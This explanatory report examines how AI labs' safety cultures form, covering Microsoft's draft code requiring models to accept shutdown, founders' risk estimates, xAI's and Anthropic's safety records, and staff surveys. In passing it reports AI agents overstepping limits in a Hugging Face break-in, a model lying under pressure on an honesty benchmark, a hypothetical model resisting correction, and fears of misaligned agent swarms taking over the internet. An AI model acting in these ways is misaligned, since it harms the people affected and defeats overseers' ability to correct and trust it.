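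At first he had little opportunity to act on it, because Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI barred the company from pursuing AGI on its own and capped the computing power it could use to train a model. Those limits had ended by November 2025, when Suleyman announced a team to build what he calls humanist superintelligence, as Fortune (2025) reports. A month later he promised that Microsoft would not keep developing a system that might "run away from us", and called this a novel position in the industry, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025). He did not say how Microsoft would recognise such a system or who would decide to stop.

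### Microsoft's code of conduct

On 14 September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for the models it builds itself. Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, describes its main provisions:

- Models must refuse to help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, whatever users or the businesses deploying them ask.
- They must accept correction and complete shutdown by authorised people.
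- They must keep their reasoning visible and may not expand the goals they receive.
- Any AI agents to which they delegate work must follow at least equally strict limits.

Under Microsoft's draft code of conduct, a model that breaks the code has failed, even if it completes its task. BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) presents this rule as an answer to the fear that AI will go to dangerous lengths to finish a job. OpenAI's agents had done something like that at Hugging Face in July, and Suleyman called the incident a warning shot.

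When Microsoft published the draft, it had not yet used it to train any model. It invited public comment for six weeks and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027. So the code can't yet explain how any Microsoft model behaves.

Much of this position could have come from Microsoft as ordinary company policy, without Suleyman. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, signed the 2023 statement on extinction before Suleyman arrived, as did Bill Gates, a co-founder who no longer worked there. In February 2025 Microsoft published a framework for its most capable models that covered advanced autonomy as well as cyberattacks and weapons. It also has a company-wide programme for responsible AI. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) lists work such as a network of 18 universities that test AI for weaknesses and training for older adults in spotting AI-enabled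 fraud. A company already doing this much would probably write rules for its own frontier models once it was free to build them. Microsoft had less need of such rules until late 2025, so their absence before then doesn't show that it was unconcerned.

One passage in the draft, though not about catastrophe, does suggest that Suleyman's opinions shaped the text and that he did more than put his name to it. In it, Microsoft declares that its AI is not conscious and rejects the idea that models might deserve welfare or have rights. Suleyman had argued in an August 2025 essay that companies should build AI for people, not to seem like a person. Anthropic calls itself deeply uncertain on the same question in its constitution for Claude, so Microsoft would not have arrived at its position by copying the industry's usual safety language.

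Microsoft began writing rules for its models at about the time the models became Suleyman's main job. BNN Bloomberg reports that the company had worked on the draft for five or six months, so the work began in March or April 2026, well before the Hugging Face break-in. In March, according to GeekWire, Nadella had taken Copilot away from Suleyman and told him to concentrate on frontier models.

Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*, reports that Nadella has also said Microsoft welcomes "deliberate pacing". Nadella has worked at Microsoft since 1992, so he didn't join through an acquisition. Suleyman may have persuaded him, but by mid-September the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were also calling for a slowdown, and Nadella could have been responding to them or to the break-ins.

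Most likely, Suleyman brought the worry and Microsoft made part of it into policy for one division. There is no sign that the worry has spread to Microsoft's employees in general. But if Microsoft trains its models on the code, even engineers who have never thought about extinction will build models that accept shutdown. A better test of whether the company shares the belief would be whether it follows the code when doing so requires a sacrifice, such as giving up a profitable model that resists correction in testing.

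### What people carry between companies

*Cultural Spawning* (Ahn and Greve, 2025) argues that founders build elements of their previous employer's culture into their startups, which partly explains why companies' cultures stay different even though companies can easily learn from one another. How much founders carry over depends on the founder and on the old employer's culture. Such carryover would help explain how concerns from DeepMind's early years reached Inflection, and it also fits Anthropic's founders.

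*Falling Not Far from the Tree* (2019) measures a similar effect for working practices. The researchers combined a survey with official registers and compared startups with the companies their founders had left and with other established companies. A startup's practices overlapped almost 10% more with those of its founder's old employer than with those of the other companies. About 70% of the pairings with unrelated companies were less alike than the average startup and its parent. If founders carried nothing over, one might expect roughly half. Founders therefore do carry practices over, but the effect is modest. They were more likely to transfer practices that were clearly defined and useful to a startup.

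A rule that a model must accept shutdown is much easier to define than general unease about superintelligence. If beliefs spread like working practices, which neither study tested, an acquiring company would adopt the newcomers' rules more readily than their fears. Microsoft's code seems to be an example.

Unlike a startup's founders, people who arrive through an acquisition join a company that already has habits. Ahn proposes in *Agreeing to Be Different* that founding teams from very different backgrounds settle their disagreements by falling back on the culture everyone already takes for granted, especially when the founders have similar power. By analogy, an unusual belief about extinction should fade when its holders mix with colleagues as equals, and survive better when one of its holders is in charge. Hassabis was put in charge of both of Google's laboratories, which may have protected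 DeepMind's outlook.

Many acquired employees leave before they can influence anybody. In *Predictable Exodus*, the management scholar J. Daniel Kim used US census records to compare people who joined companies through the purchase of a high-tech startup with similar people hired in the usual way. In the first year, 33% of the acquired workers left, compared with 12% of the others. Kim's explanation is that ordinary recruits choose their new employer, while acquired workers mostly don't. Some of the sorting that usually happens before people join therefore happens afterwards, when they leave. People at Inflection had more choice than most acquired workers, because they joined Microsoft only if they accepted its offers.

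Donald Hambrick and Albert Cannella found in a 1993 study of acquired companies that executives were less likely to leave when they received a senior post in the combined company. Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman all received such posts. DeepMind's history fits evidence that some company cultures stay stable through large acquisitions.

### Groups that returned

Character.AI, a chatbot startup, is a contrasting case because its founders had left Google out of impatience with its caution. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas left in 2021 to start the company because Google would not release a chatbot they had built there. In August 2024 Google paid a reported $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and hired back the two founders, along with about thirty of the startup's roughly 130 employees. Shazeer became one of the technical leaders of Gemini.

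An acqui-hire can therefore bring in eagerness to release as easily as worry. Shazeer's return probably didn't change Google's attitude much, because Google had already been releasing chatbots for over a year. It had adopted his position while he was away, under pressure from ChatGPT. Neither founder is known for a view on extinction, and wanting to release a chatbot in 2021 isn't evidence that someone thinks superintelligence is safe.

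In January 2026 OpenAI rehired Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, two cofounders of Mira Murati's startup Thinking Machines, and their colleague Sam Schoenholz. Zoph had resigned from OpenAI on the same day as Murati in September 2024 and was away for less than sixteen months. Nothing in the public record connects his departure or return with beliefs about catastrophe.

Returns like these complicate any count of turnover. Zoph would count as a stayer in a comparison of OpenAI's staff in August 2024 and February 2026, but as an entrant if the comparison started in January 2025. If returning employees hold views that OpenAI helped form, they change the average view there less than outsiders would.

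### When a group's view survives

| | Did the group stay together? | What authority did its leader gain? | Who controls releases? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind at Google | Largely, as a separate lab until 2023 | Head of the merged lab after nine years | Google's leadership, with Hassabis a senior voice |
| Inflection at Microsoft | Most of the staff moved together | Head of consumer AI, then of frontier models only | Others run Copilot |
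| Character.AI at Google | About a quarter of the staff moved | A technical leader of Gemini | Google's leadership |
| Thinking Machines at OpenAI | A few people returned | Less clear | OpenAI's leadership |

Staying together seems to help a group keep its own view. DeepMind had its own offices in London and hired its own researchers for nine years, so it could keep attracting and selecting people who shared the founders' concerns in a way that thirty people scattered through Google could not have.

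The effect of new hires on a company's beliefs depends more on where they work than on how many they are. Inflection's seventy people joined a company of more than 200,000. If all seventy had put the risk of catastrophe at 30% and everyone else at 5%, Microsoft's average would have risen by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. In a division of 500 people that trains frontier models, the same seventy would raise the average from 5% to 8.5%. Microsoft put their leader in charge of the relevant division.

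Even there, the group is becoming a smaller part of the whole. *Microsoft 2.5* (Foley, 2026) reports that by August 2026 Ali Farhadi, who had previously run the Allen Institute for AI, was leading Microsoft's Superintelligence team and describing its long-term mission as self-sufficiency. Other researchers from the institute had joined him. Microsoft's future models will reflect the outlook of more than one group brought in from outside.

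Control over releases is probably the hardest power for an acquired group to get, because the buyer earns its money from them. Suleyman's narrower job gave him more say over how Microsoft trains its models and less over what it sells. Jacob Andreou, a former Snap executive, now runs Copilot with 11,000 people under him (Constantin, 2026, *The 33-year-old ex-Snap exec Nadella is trusting to fix Copilot*). Copilot has relied heavily on OpenAI's models, which the code doesn't cover. Even in his own division, Suleyman has a commercial task. In a memo reproduced in Neowin's *Microsoft reshuffles Copilot leadership as it doubles down on its superintelligence mission*, he promised to deliver world-class models over five years and make AI cheaper for Microsoft to run.

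Inflection's status as a public benefit corporation stayed with what was left of the company, so Suleyman's influence at Microsoft depends on a job that Nadella gave him and has already redefined once.

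## What founders say about the risk and what their labs do

Mustafa Suleyman can act on his worries only as far as Microsoft lets him, but Elon Musk and Dario Amodei run the labs they founded. If founder imprinting works in a simple way, labs with worried founders should be more careful than other labs. Musk and Amodei have given almost the same odds of disaster, so on that view xAI and Anthropic should be about equally careful.

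### What each founder was estimating

The founders' best-known statements come from different years and answer different questions.

| Founder | Date | What he was talking about | What he said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | 2011 | Whether "badly done AI" would cause human extinction, within about a year of reaching human level | Maybe 5%, maybe 50% |
| Sam Altman | February 2015 | How superhuman AI ranks among threats to humanity's existence | Probably the greatest |
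| Dario Amodei | October 2023 | Whether something would go catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilization | 10% to 25% |
| Elon Musk | February 2025 | Whether AI would annihilate humanity | About 20% |
| Demis Hassabis | July 2025 | His p(doom) | No number, but above zero and probably not negligible |

*Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes Altman, Legg and Amodei together, but their statements are hard to compare. Altman only ranked AI against other threats, in a blog post he wrote some months before he co-founded OpenAI. Someone could agree with him and still put the risk at 1%, if they thought every other threat was smaller.

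Legg's answer assumes that developers get AI wrong. If he thought there was a 30% chance of that, his overall estimate would have been between 1.5% and 15%. Amodei's 10% to 25% includes disasters that many people survive and misuse of AI by people or governments, so his estimate for extinction alone should be lower. Taken literally, their answers imply that Musk is more worried than Amodei.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) has since argued that the risk depends on what developers and governments do, and that the right choices could make it very small. He rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, like a roll of the dice. On that view, his estimate of 10% to 25% was partly a forecast of how well people would behave, including those at his own company.

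### xAI under Musk

Musk was worried about AI long before he founded his own lab, xAI. He fell out with Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, over whether it would matter if machines replaced humanity, and Page called him a "specieist". In March 2023, about two weeks after incorporating xAI, Musk joined other signatories of an open letter in asking every lab to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months.

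xAI began as a public benefit corporation, as Anthropic did, but CNBC later found that it had given up that status by May 2024. On 9 July 2025 it released Grok 4, its most capable model, without any account of its safety tests. The day before, the version of Grok on Musk's social network X had praised Hitler. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the lack of documentation reckless, and Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, was equally harsh. Both worked for competitors. Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, answered that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities.

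xAI published a model card with some results six weeks later, along with a risk management framework that was more than three months late. The framework's test for loss of control was a benchmark called MASK, which measures how often a model under pressure contradicts what it says when nobody is pressing it. xAI would accept a model that lied in fewer than half of the cases, and Grok 4 lied in 43%. That is a lenient standard for a company whose founder sees a 20% chance of annihilation.

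At the launch of Grok 4, Musk said AI would most likely be good for humanity, and that even if it wasn't, he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen".

By the end of March 2026, all eleven of Musk's co-founders at xAI had left, according to press reports. There is little sign that fear of catastrophe drove most of them out, and Musk had reorganised the company that winter and dismissed some people. Igor Babuschkin, who left in August 2025, is a partial exception, because he said he would fund research on AI safety. In January 2026, during a scandal over Grok making sexualised images of real people, CNN reported that three senior members of an already small safety team had left in the previous weeks. An anonymous former employee told The Verge that safety was "a dead org" at xAI, which is one person's opinion but is consistent with the company's record.

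xAI now belongs to SpaceX, where Musk holds most of the votes, so he has as much control over the lab as before. He responded favourably when Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, as Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes. Supporting a slowdown that every lab would have to join costs much less than slowing down alone.

### Anthropic's changed commitments

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if a model's abilities outran the company's safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped its promise to do this unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Under the new policy, Anthropic promises regular public reports on risk. It also promises a delay, but only if its leaders think that they are ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe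 is significant. By September Karpf was describing Anthropic as winning the race, so the first condition may already hold.

In June, Amodei called on governments to require testing for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had been drastically speeding up AI research since about the summer, and the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents would do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

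He committed Anthropic to one step immediately, giving outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. His essay of 30 November proposed a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing of the whole frontier. He still opposes a pause because authoritarian states might get ahead, AI has great benefits, and he thinks developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

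Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, reports that Amodei wants a legal speed limit requiring labs to wait 60 to 90 days between training a new frontier model and using it to help build better ones, and that Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait. Anthropic is also delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers a 14-day wait for each new model absurdly short. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that there will be six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and some decisive level of capability. Waiting 14 days each time would add 84 days. Waiting 60 to 90 days would add 360 to 540 days, which is close to the year or two Amodei asked for in September. Both totals are upper limits on the delay, because older models can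 keep helping with the research while the new one is held back.

### The November statement and Anthropic's answer

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and employees, and of quietly weakening its pledges. In *AISN #86*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) count more than 1,000 signatories within a week.

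The first charge is largely true by Anthropic's own account. *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, and acknowledges that full self-improvement by AI might raise the risk of people losing control of it.

However, the statement doesn't show that Anthropic is more dangerous than its rivals. Constantin (2026) points out in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the signatories include both safety researchers and accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible. They can agree that Anthropic is hypocritical while disagreeing about whether AI is dangerous. Babuschkin signed, and Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had advised xAI.

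Amodei's November essay came twelve days later and can be read as a reply. He denies that the "race to the top" means rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds the unsafe kind. He tries to get rivals to copy Anthropic's practices by having new recruits tell the companies they turned down which practices won them over. He concedes that leading the field gives Anthropic more influence but also speeds everyone up, and that the company has made many mistakes. He points to occasions when it gave up revenue or part of its lead. This is a fair answer to the charge of hypocrisy, but the pledge remains weakened.

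The Center for AI Safety also accused Anthropic of lobbying to weaken safety bills. Anthropic's draft of a federal bill had leaked in October. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, said the draft put existing proposals into legal language and left out some things Anthropic would like in law. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that people read a circulated draft as what a company is asking for, so the omissions matter.

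### What the safety ratings measure

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated the frameworks of twelve companies for SaferAI, a nonprofit. Its 65 criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, cover how a company plans to identify, analyse, reduce and govern risks. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of every competitor would score 54%. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate.

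These scores are for documents, so a lab scores well for a good policy even if it ignores it, and badly if it doesn't publish its procedures, however carefully it tests. For the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, a panel of experts grades companies on more kinds of evidence, including safety benchmarks, whistleblowing policies and what companies disclose about their tests. The index comes closer to measuring conduct, but it still depends heavily on what companies reveal.

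| Lab | SaferAI's score, July 2025 | AI Safety Index, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C |
| Meta | 22% | D |
| xAI | 18% | D |

xAI released Grok 4 without documentation in the same month that SaferAI gave it 18%, only two points less than Google DeepMind. Both sets of ratings also predate Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, signed the November statement even though his institute's index had put Anthropic first. There is no contradiction in that, because the index gave no company better than a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe.

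Staff numbers would show more directly how much effort each lab puts into safety. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) suggests that everyone working on AI safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

Musk and Amodei gave similar odds of catastrophe, but their labs are at opposite ends of the table. Musk's lab got the same grade as Mark Zuckerberg's, a D, although the two men disagree about catastrophe. Five labs are too few for statistical analysis, but they are enough to show that a founder's odds alone don't determine how careful the lab is.

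### Competition, rivals and sincerity

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes the labs as stuck in a collective action problem, in which a lab that stops alone achieves little. It estimates that even if the whole United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

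Competition explains Anthropic's conduct fairly well. Kaplan gave it as the reason for dropping the pledge, and it would explain why Amodei wants everyone to wait 60 to 90 days but adopts a 14-day wait when acting alone. But it doesn't explain Grok 4's missing documentation. If Hendrycks was right that xAI had already run the tests, writing them up would have taken little time, and OpenAI and Anthropic usually wrote up theirs under the same pressure.

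A founder may also build something he fears because he thinks his rivals are worse. Anthropic calls its decision to do so a "calculated bet", in a passage that Lawfare quotes. Musk once reasoned similarly when he helped found OpenAI as a counterweight to Google. But in June 2025 he said that he had been dragging his feet on AI until he realised it was happening with or without him, and that he would rather be a participant than a spectator. That explanation includes no claim that xAI would develop AI more safely than its rivals. In May 2026 SpaceX even agreed to rent Anthropic the computing power of Colossus 1, xAI's first large data centre.

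The founders may not mean what they say. *Making Sense of the Death Race* suggests that many of them accept the arguments in the abstract without really expecting the people they know to die. It adds that in 2015, talking about the end of the world could bring money and respect. Karpf raises a more ordinary suspicion about Amodei, who proposed that everyone slow down when his own company was ahead and preparing to sell shares.

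But Amodei was working on AI's risks in 2016, years before he had a company to promote. Anthropic also warned investors that its stance on safety could bring political backlash (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). The 14-day wait is weaker evidence of sincerity, because it seems to have done Anthropic little harm. The company's shares rose by about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. In 2024 Musk supported a California safety bill that would have applied to xAI. He probably believes the danger is real and thinks little can be done to prevent it.

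### When a belief does not become a routine

Musk's fear may be real but never have become part of the weekly work of xAI's staff. This may be partly because he has his own theory of safety. When he launched xAI in 2023, he argued that a maximally curious AI would want to keep humanity around because people are interesting. Someone who believes this would try to make a model truthful, and might see filters and refusals as a kind of censorship. So his beliefs could have shaped xAI a great deal without making it cautious.

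Colleagues also influence what people do. Li and Van den Steen (2019), in *Birds of a Feather . . . Enforce Social Norms?*, model how people come to enforce norms they privately dislike. Five employees each prefer one of two courses of action, say testing for longer or releasing sooner, and nobody can see anyone else's preference. Each makes a public choice that everyone can see, and they then vote on whom to remove. A random newcomer replaces anyone who loses a majority vote. There are up to three rounds of voting, and at the end each person makes a private choice that nobody sees. An employee's payoff is

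U + (±V ± v) + the sum over colleagues of (±W ± w).

U is the benefit of belonging to the organization. V and v are what she gains when her own public and private choices match her preference, or loses when they don't. W and w are the corresponding gains or losses from each colleague's public and private choices.

In the first round everyone chooses honestly. Suppose three of the five prefer to release sooner. They vote out the other two, because people who choose testing in public will probably also choose it in private. Half the newcomers would rather test, but they can see which side is in charge, so they choose to release. If someone with very strong views then insists on testing, the newcomers who agree with her vote to remove her, since sparing her would reveal their own preference. They follow that preference only in the last vote and the private choice, when nobody can punish them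 any more.

This works only if the job is attractive (a high U), so that people fear losing it, and conforming in public is easy (a low V). Colleagues' choices must also matter enough for people to remove each other over them. But if those choices matter too much, dissenters would rather be thrown out than conform, and the organization ends up with people who really agree.

A norm can also outlast the people who wanted it. The original three might leave one at a time, with nobody able to tell which of their colleagues believed in the norm. If all five employees are now random draws from an evenly split pool, the chance that at most one supports the norm is (1 + 5)/32, or about 19%. All five may still enforce it because each fears what the others would do. Li and Van den Steen think the extreme case, in which nobody supports the norm, is unlikely in practice.

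Nobody has tested the model on AI labs, but it could apply to two of them. At xAI, employees who wanted more testing could have gone along with fast releases and disapproved of colleagues who asked for delays. At Anthropic, the model would predict stronger norms about what people say than about what they sacrifice, because speaking is easier than giving something up. Miles McCain's remark that optimism was not "the Anthropic way" describes a norm about what people say. A lab could have a strong norm of talking gravely about extinction and a much weaker norm of stopping work because of the risk.

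Norms may explain why Musk's staff went along with releasing Grok 4 without a safety report, but the model is less useful for explaining why he allowed it. Employees in the model have equal votes, while Musk can overrule everyone at xAI. Li and Van den Steen also suggest that people whose beliefs are beyond doubt have the least need to conform. Few people doubt that Musk fears AI, so he could have insisted on a report without risking his position.

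Amodei and his co-founders acted on their fear of catastrophe by establishing a charter, a scaling policy and an executive post responsible for risk. Musk gave up xAI's charter as a public benefit corporation and was late to adopt a framework, whose requirements were weak. This difference in safeguards explains more of the gap between the two labs than the founders' estimates of the risk do. But safeguards restrain founders only as long as the founders leave them in place, and in February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its most demanding one.

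## What the staff of different labs say they believe

Several founders have estimated the risk of catastrophe, but hardly anyone has asked their employees for an estimate. No published survey appears to compare beliefs about this risk across labs. The closest evidence comes from a statement that lab employees signed, a set of interviews, surveys of AI researchers in general and Anthropic's poll of its own staff.

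Each of these sources shows a gap between groups that could have several causes. People may have chosen a job because of what they already believed, seen things at work that changed their minds, or picked up a view from colleagues.

### Who signed "Pacing the Frontier"

The staff letter "Pacing the Frontier" came out on July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. It warns that automating AI research could make AI advance faster than people can understand or control it, and says that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

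A copy of the list made that day, also titled *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signers. Anthropic had 533, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. That evening Andrew Trask divided the latest counts by the number of employees on LinkedIn. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces the results:

| Employer | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn | Share who signed |
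|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Trask gave no rate for Meta, and Mowshowitz noted that xAI was conspicuously absent. Anthropic's lead would make sense if it had attracted the most worried people. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community.

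The rates are a poor measure of belief, partly because LinkedIn's headcounts are rough. Palazzolo's estimate of about 3,000 Anthropic employees in May would nearly double the company's rate, to 18%, although Nolan's figure of more than 5,000 in November is closer to LinkedIn's. The headcounts also include salespeople and recruiters, a few of whom signed, so a lab with a large sales force could have a low rate even if all its researchers were worried. Google's signers include a security officer from its cloud business, so the signatures and the headcount may not cover the same part of the company.

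Signing was also easier at some labs than at others. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Dario Amodei and several of his co-founders signed it, so Anthropic employees who signed were agreeing with their boss. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg complained about "doom" the same day, so each of the 62 signatures from Meta probably took more conviction. Nearly a quarter of all signers withheld their names, and others who feared the consequences presumably didn't sign at all.

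Two labs whose staff are equally worried could have very different signing rates. If a fifth of the staff at each lab are worried, and half of the worried staff sign at the lab whose chief executive has signed but only a tenth sign at the other, the rates are 10% and 2%. That is about the gap between Anthropic and Google. Company endorsement can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI also endorsed the statement and its chief scientist signed, yet its rate was only a third of Anthropic's.

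Even an accurate rate would be weak evidence of beliefs about catastrophe, because the statement asks for tools to slow development, not for a slowdown. Mowshowitz thinks the statement is deliberately vague, so that people could sign it without accepting any particular view of the danger. Nate Soares complained that "emerging risks" could mean models breaking out of test environments or machines replacing humanity.

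The signers read the request differently. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" that people must slow down to survive. His colleague Dean Ball did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent to have no plan. Amodei and Jacob Coxon both signed as Anthropic employees, six weeks before Coxon resigned over what the company was doing. Signing does not show how high a person thinks the risk is, because someone who puts it at 2% could sign and someone who puts it at 50% could refuse on the grounds that the request is too weak.

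Some signers described changing their minds because of what they had seen. Matthew Rahtz, who had worked on measuring AI capabilities for three years, wrote that the recent pace of progress had still shocked him. Stephanie Chan wrote that progress kept surprising her however often she updated her predictions. Both work at Google, which had the lowest of the three rates. Staff at all three companies build frontier models, so exposure to the technology doesn't easily explain why Anthropic's rate was five times Google's.

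Famous researchers signed at a much higher rate than other staff, which fits Samuel Marks's remark that senior people are more concerned. But the organisers seem to have focused on recruiting famous researchers, who can also find another job more easily if signing causes trouble.

A secret ballot with the same wording, given to randomly chosen technical staff at each lab, would show how much of the gap comes from such pressures. If Anthropic's lead shrank, much of it would have come from who felt free or encouraged to sign. If the lead remained, the staff's beliefs would differ, though the ballot wouldn't show whether they differed before they joined.

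### Labs and universities

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about whether AI would come to do AI research itself, what risks this would bring and whether colleagues discussed it. Seven worked at frontier labs, four used to work at one, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

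Twenty of the 25 called automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But lab researchers mostly saw a clear path to it through gradual improvements, while academics more often expected obstacles that would require new ideas. Everyone at a lab reported regular discussions of self-improving AI at work. Many academics had given it little thought, and a PhD student doubted that most AI researchers think about it at all.

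The interviewees offered all three explanations themselves. One former lab researcher credited first-hand experience, saying that people inside the labs had watched models improve for years and had seen the arguments for an imminent slowdown turn out to be false. Lab participants also described selection, saying that "deep believers" tend to leave academia for the labs.

One lab researcher said that leaders raised these worries themselves and encouraged staff to think about them. A PhD student said that an academic who raises them may be "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". So social pressure may exaggerate the gap between lab staff and academics, by leading lab staff to play down their doubts and academics to play down their fears. Some sceptical interviewees also said that labs have an incentive to exaggerate what AI will do because they depend on investors.

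The four people who had left labs had mixed views on the path to automated research. If seeing the technology from inside fully explained the views of current lab staff, these four should have shared them. Perhaps they drifted back towards the opinions of people outside, but they may also have left because they had doubts, and four people are too few to tell. A larger study could ask people shortly before they leave a lab and again a year later.

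A professor in China told the interviewers that AI companies there mostly want to make money from applications and that people think an intelligence explosion is far off. This is one professor's impression, but if it is true of the engineers who build China's most advanced models, working on such models isn't enough to make people worry about self-improving AI.

The sample limits what the study can show about the wider gap. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only one in seven took part. They found most participants through papers and workshops on subjects close to self-improving AI, and others through personal contacts, including some made in a training programme for AI safety researchers. Academics chosen this way have probably thought about the subject more than most, so the gap between labs and universities as a whole may be larger. The gap may also have narrowed since 2025,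 because academics had more room to change their minds. The study pools the labs, so it can't show whether Anthropic's researchers differ from Meta's.

### Safety researchers, academics and engineers

In the 2025 survey of 111 experts that found two clusters of opinion, Field also compared professions. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These are the average ratings for three of them:

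| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The safety researchers' averages suggest that only seven of them answered these questions. If one of the seven had answered 5 instead of 1 to the first statement, the average would have risen from 1.57 to 2.14. That would still be well below the other groups' averages, but the decimals mean little with so few answers. The averages in the last row also show that people can think the risks are overstated and still want researchers to be concerned about them.

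Selection is the obvious explanation for the safety researchers' answers. Most of them came from a fellowship on preventing the risks, and few people who thought those risks overstated would have applied. Working on safety may also have made them more worried, but a survey taken at one time can't separate the two effects.

The comparison between academics and industry is more informative, because both groups include people who chose their jobs for many different reasons. The industry group was slightly less worried, which is evidence against the idea that building AI for a living makes people afraid of it. But "industry" covers engineers at any company that uses machine learning, and most of them have probably never seen an unreleased frontier model.

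Field also tested whether arguments change minds by randomly assigning each respondent one of four short readings. Three were warnings about powerful technology, written by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner and the technologist Bill Joy. The fourth, a Wired article that did not mention extinction, was the control. Opinions hardly changed, and the differences between the readings were not statistically significant.

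This is weak evidence that experts resist updating. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 per text, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. Reading an essay for five minutes is also very different from watching models improve for a year. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated only weakly with agreement that the risks are overstated (−0.23), accounting for about 5% of the variation in answers.

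Larger surveys exist, but they don't sample particular labs. Field cites one in which AI Impacts questioned thousands of people who had published machine learning papers. Roughly 40% of respondents put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%. If a lab hired at random from this group and nobody changed their mind afterwards, about 40% of its researchers would also put the chance above 10%. If a lab's share were far from 40%, the lab would have either hired people with unusual views or changed their views. Nobody has published this share for any lab.

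The Pew Research Center has surveyed AI experts and US adults. Eileen Yam, who directs its research on science and society, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that there was a "night and day" gap between optimistic experts and a wary public. So as a group, people who know AI well are not gloomier about it than everyone else. But someone can be optimistic about AI's overall effects and still fear catastrophe. Amodei, for example, expects enormous benefits and also fears disaster.

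### Anthropic's survey of its own staff

Anthropic has published the most detailed evidence on what one lab's employees expect. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of responding staff think AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. More than half of the staff think AI could by then do at least 80% of their current work, while 5% of US workers expect the same of their own jobs.

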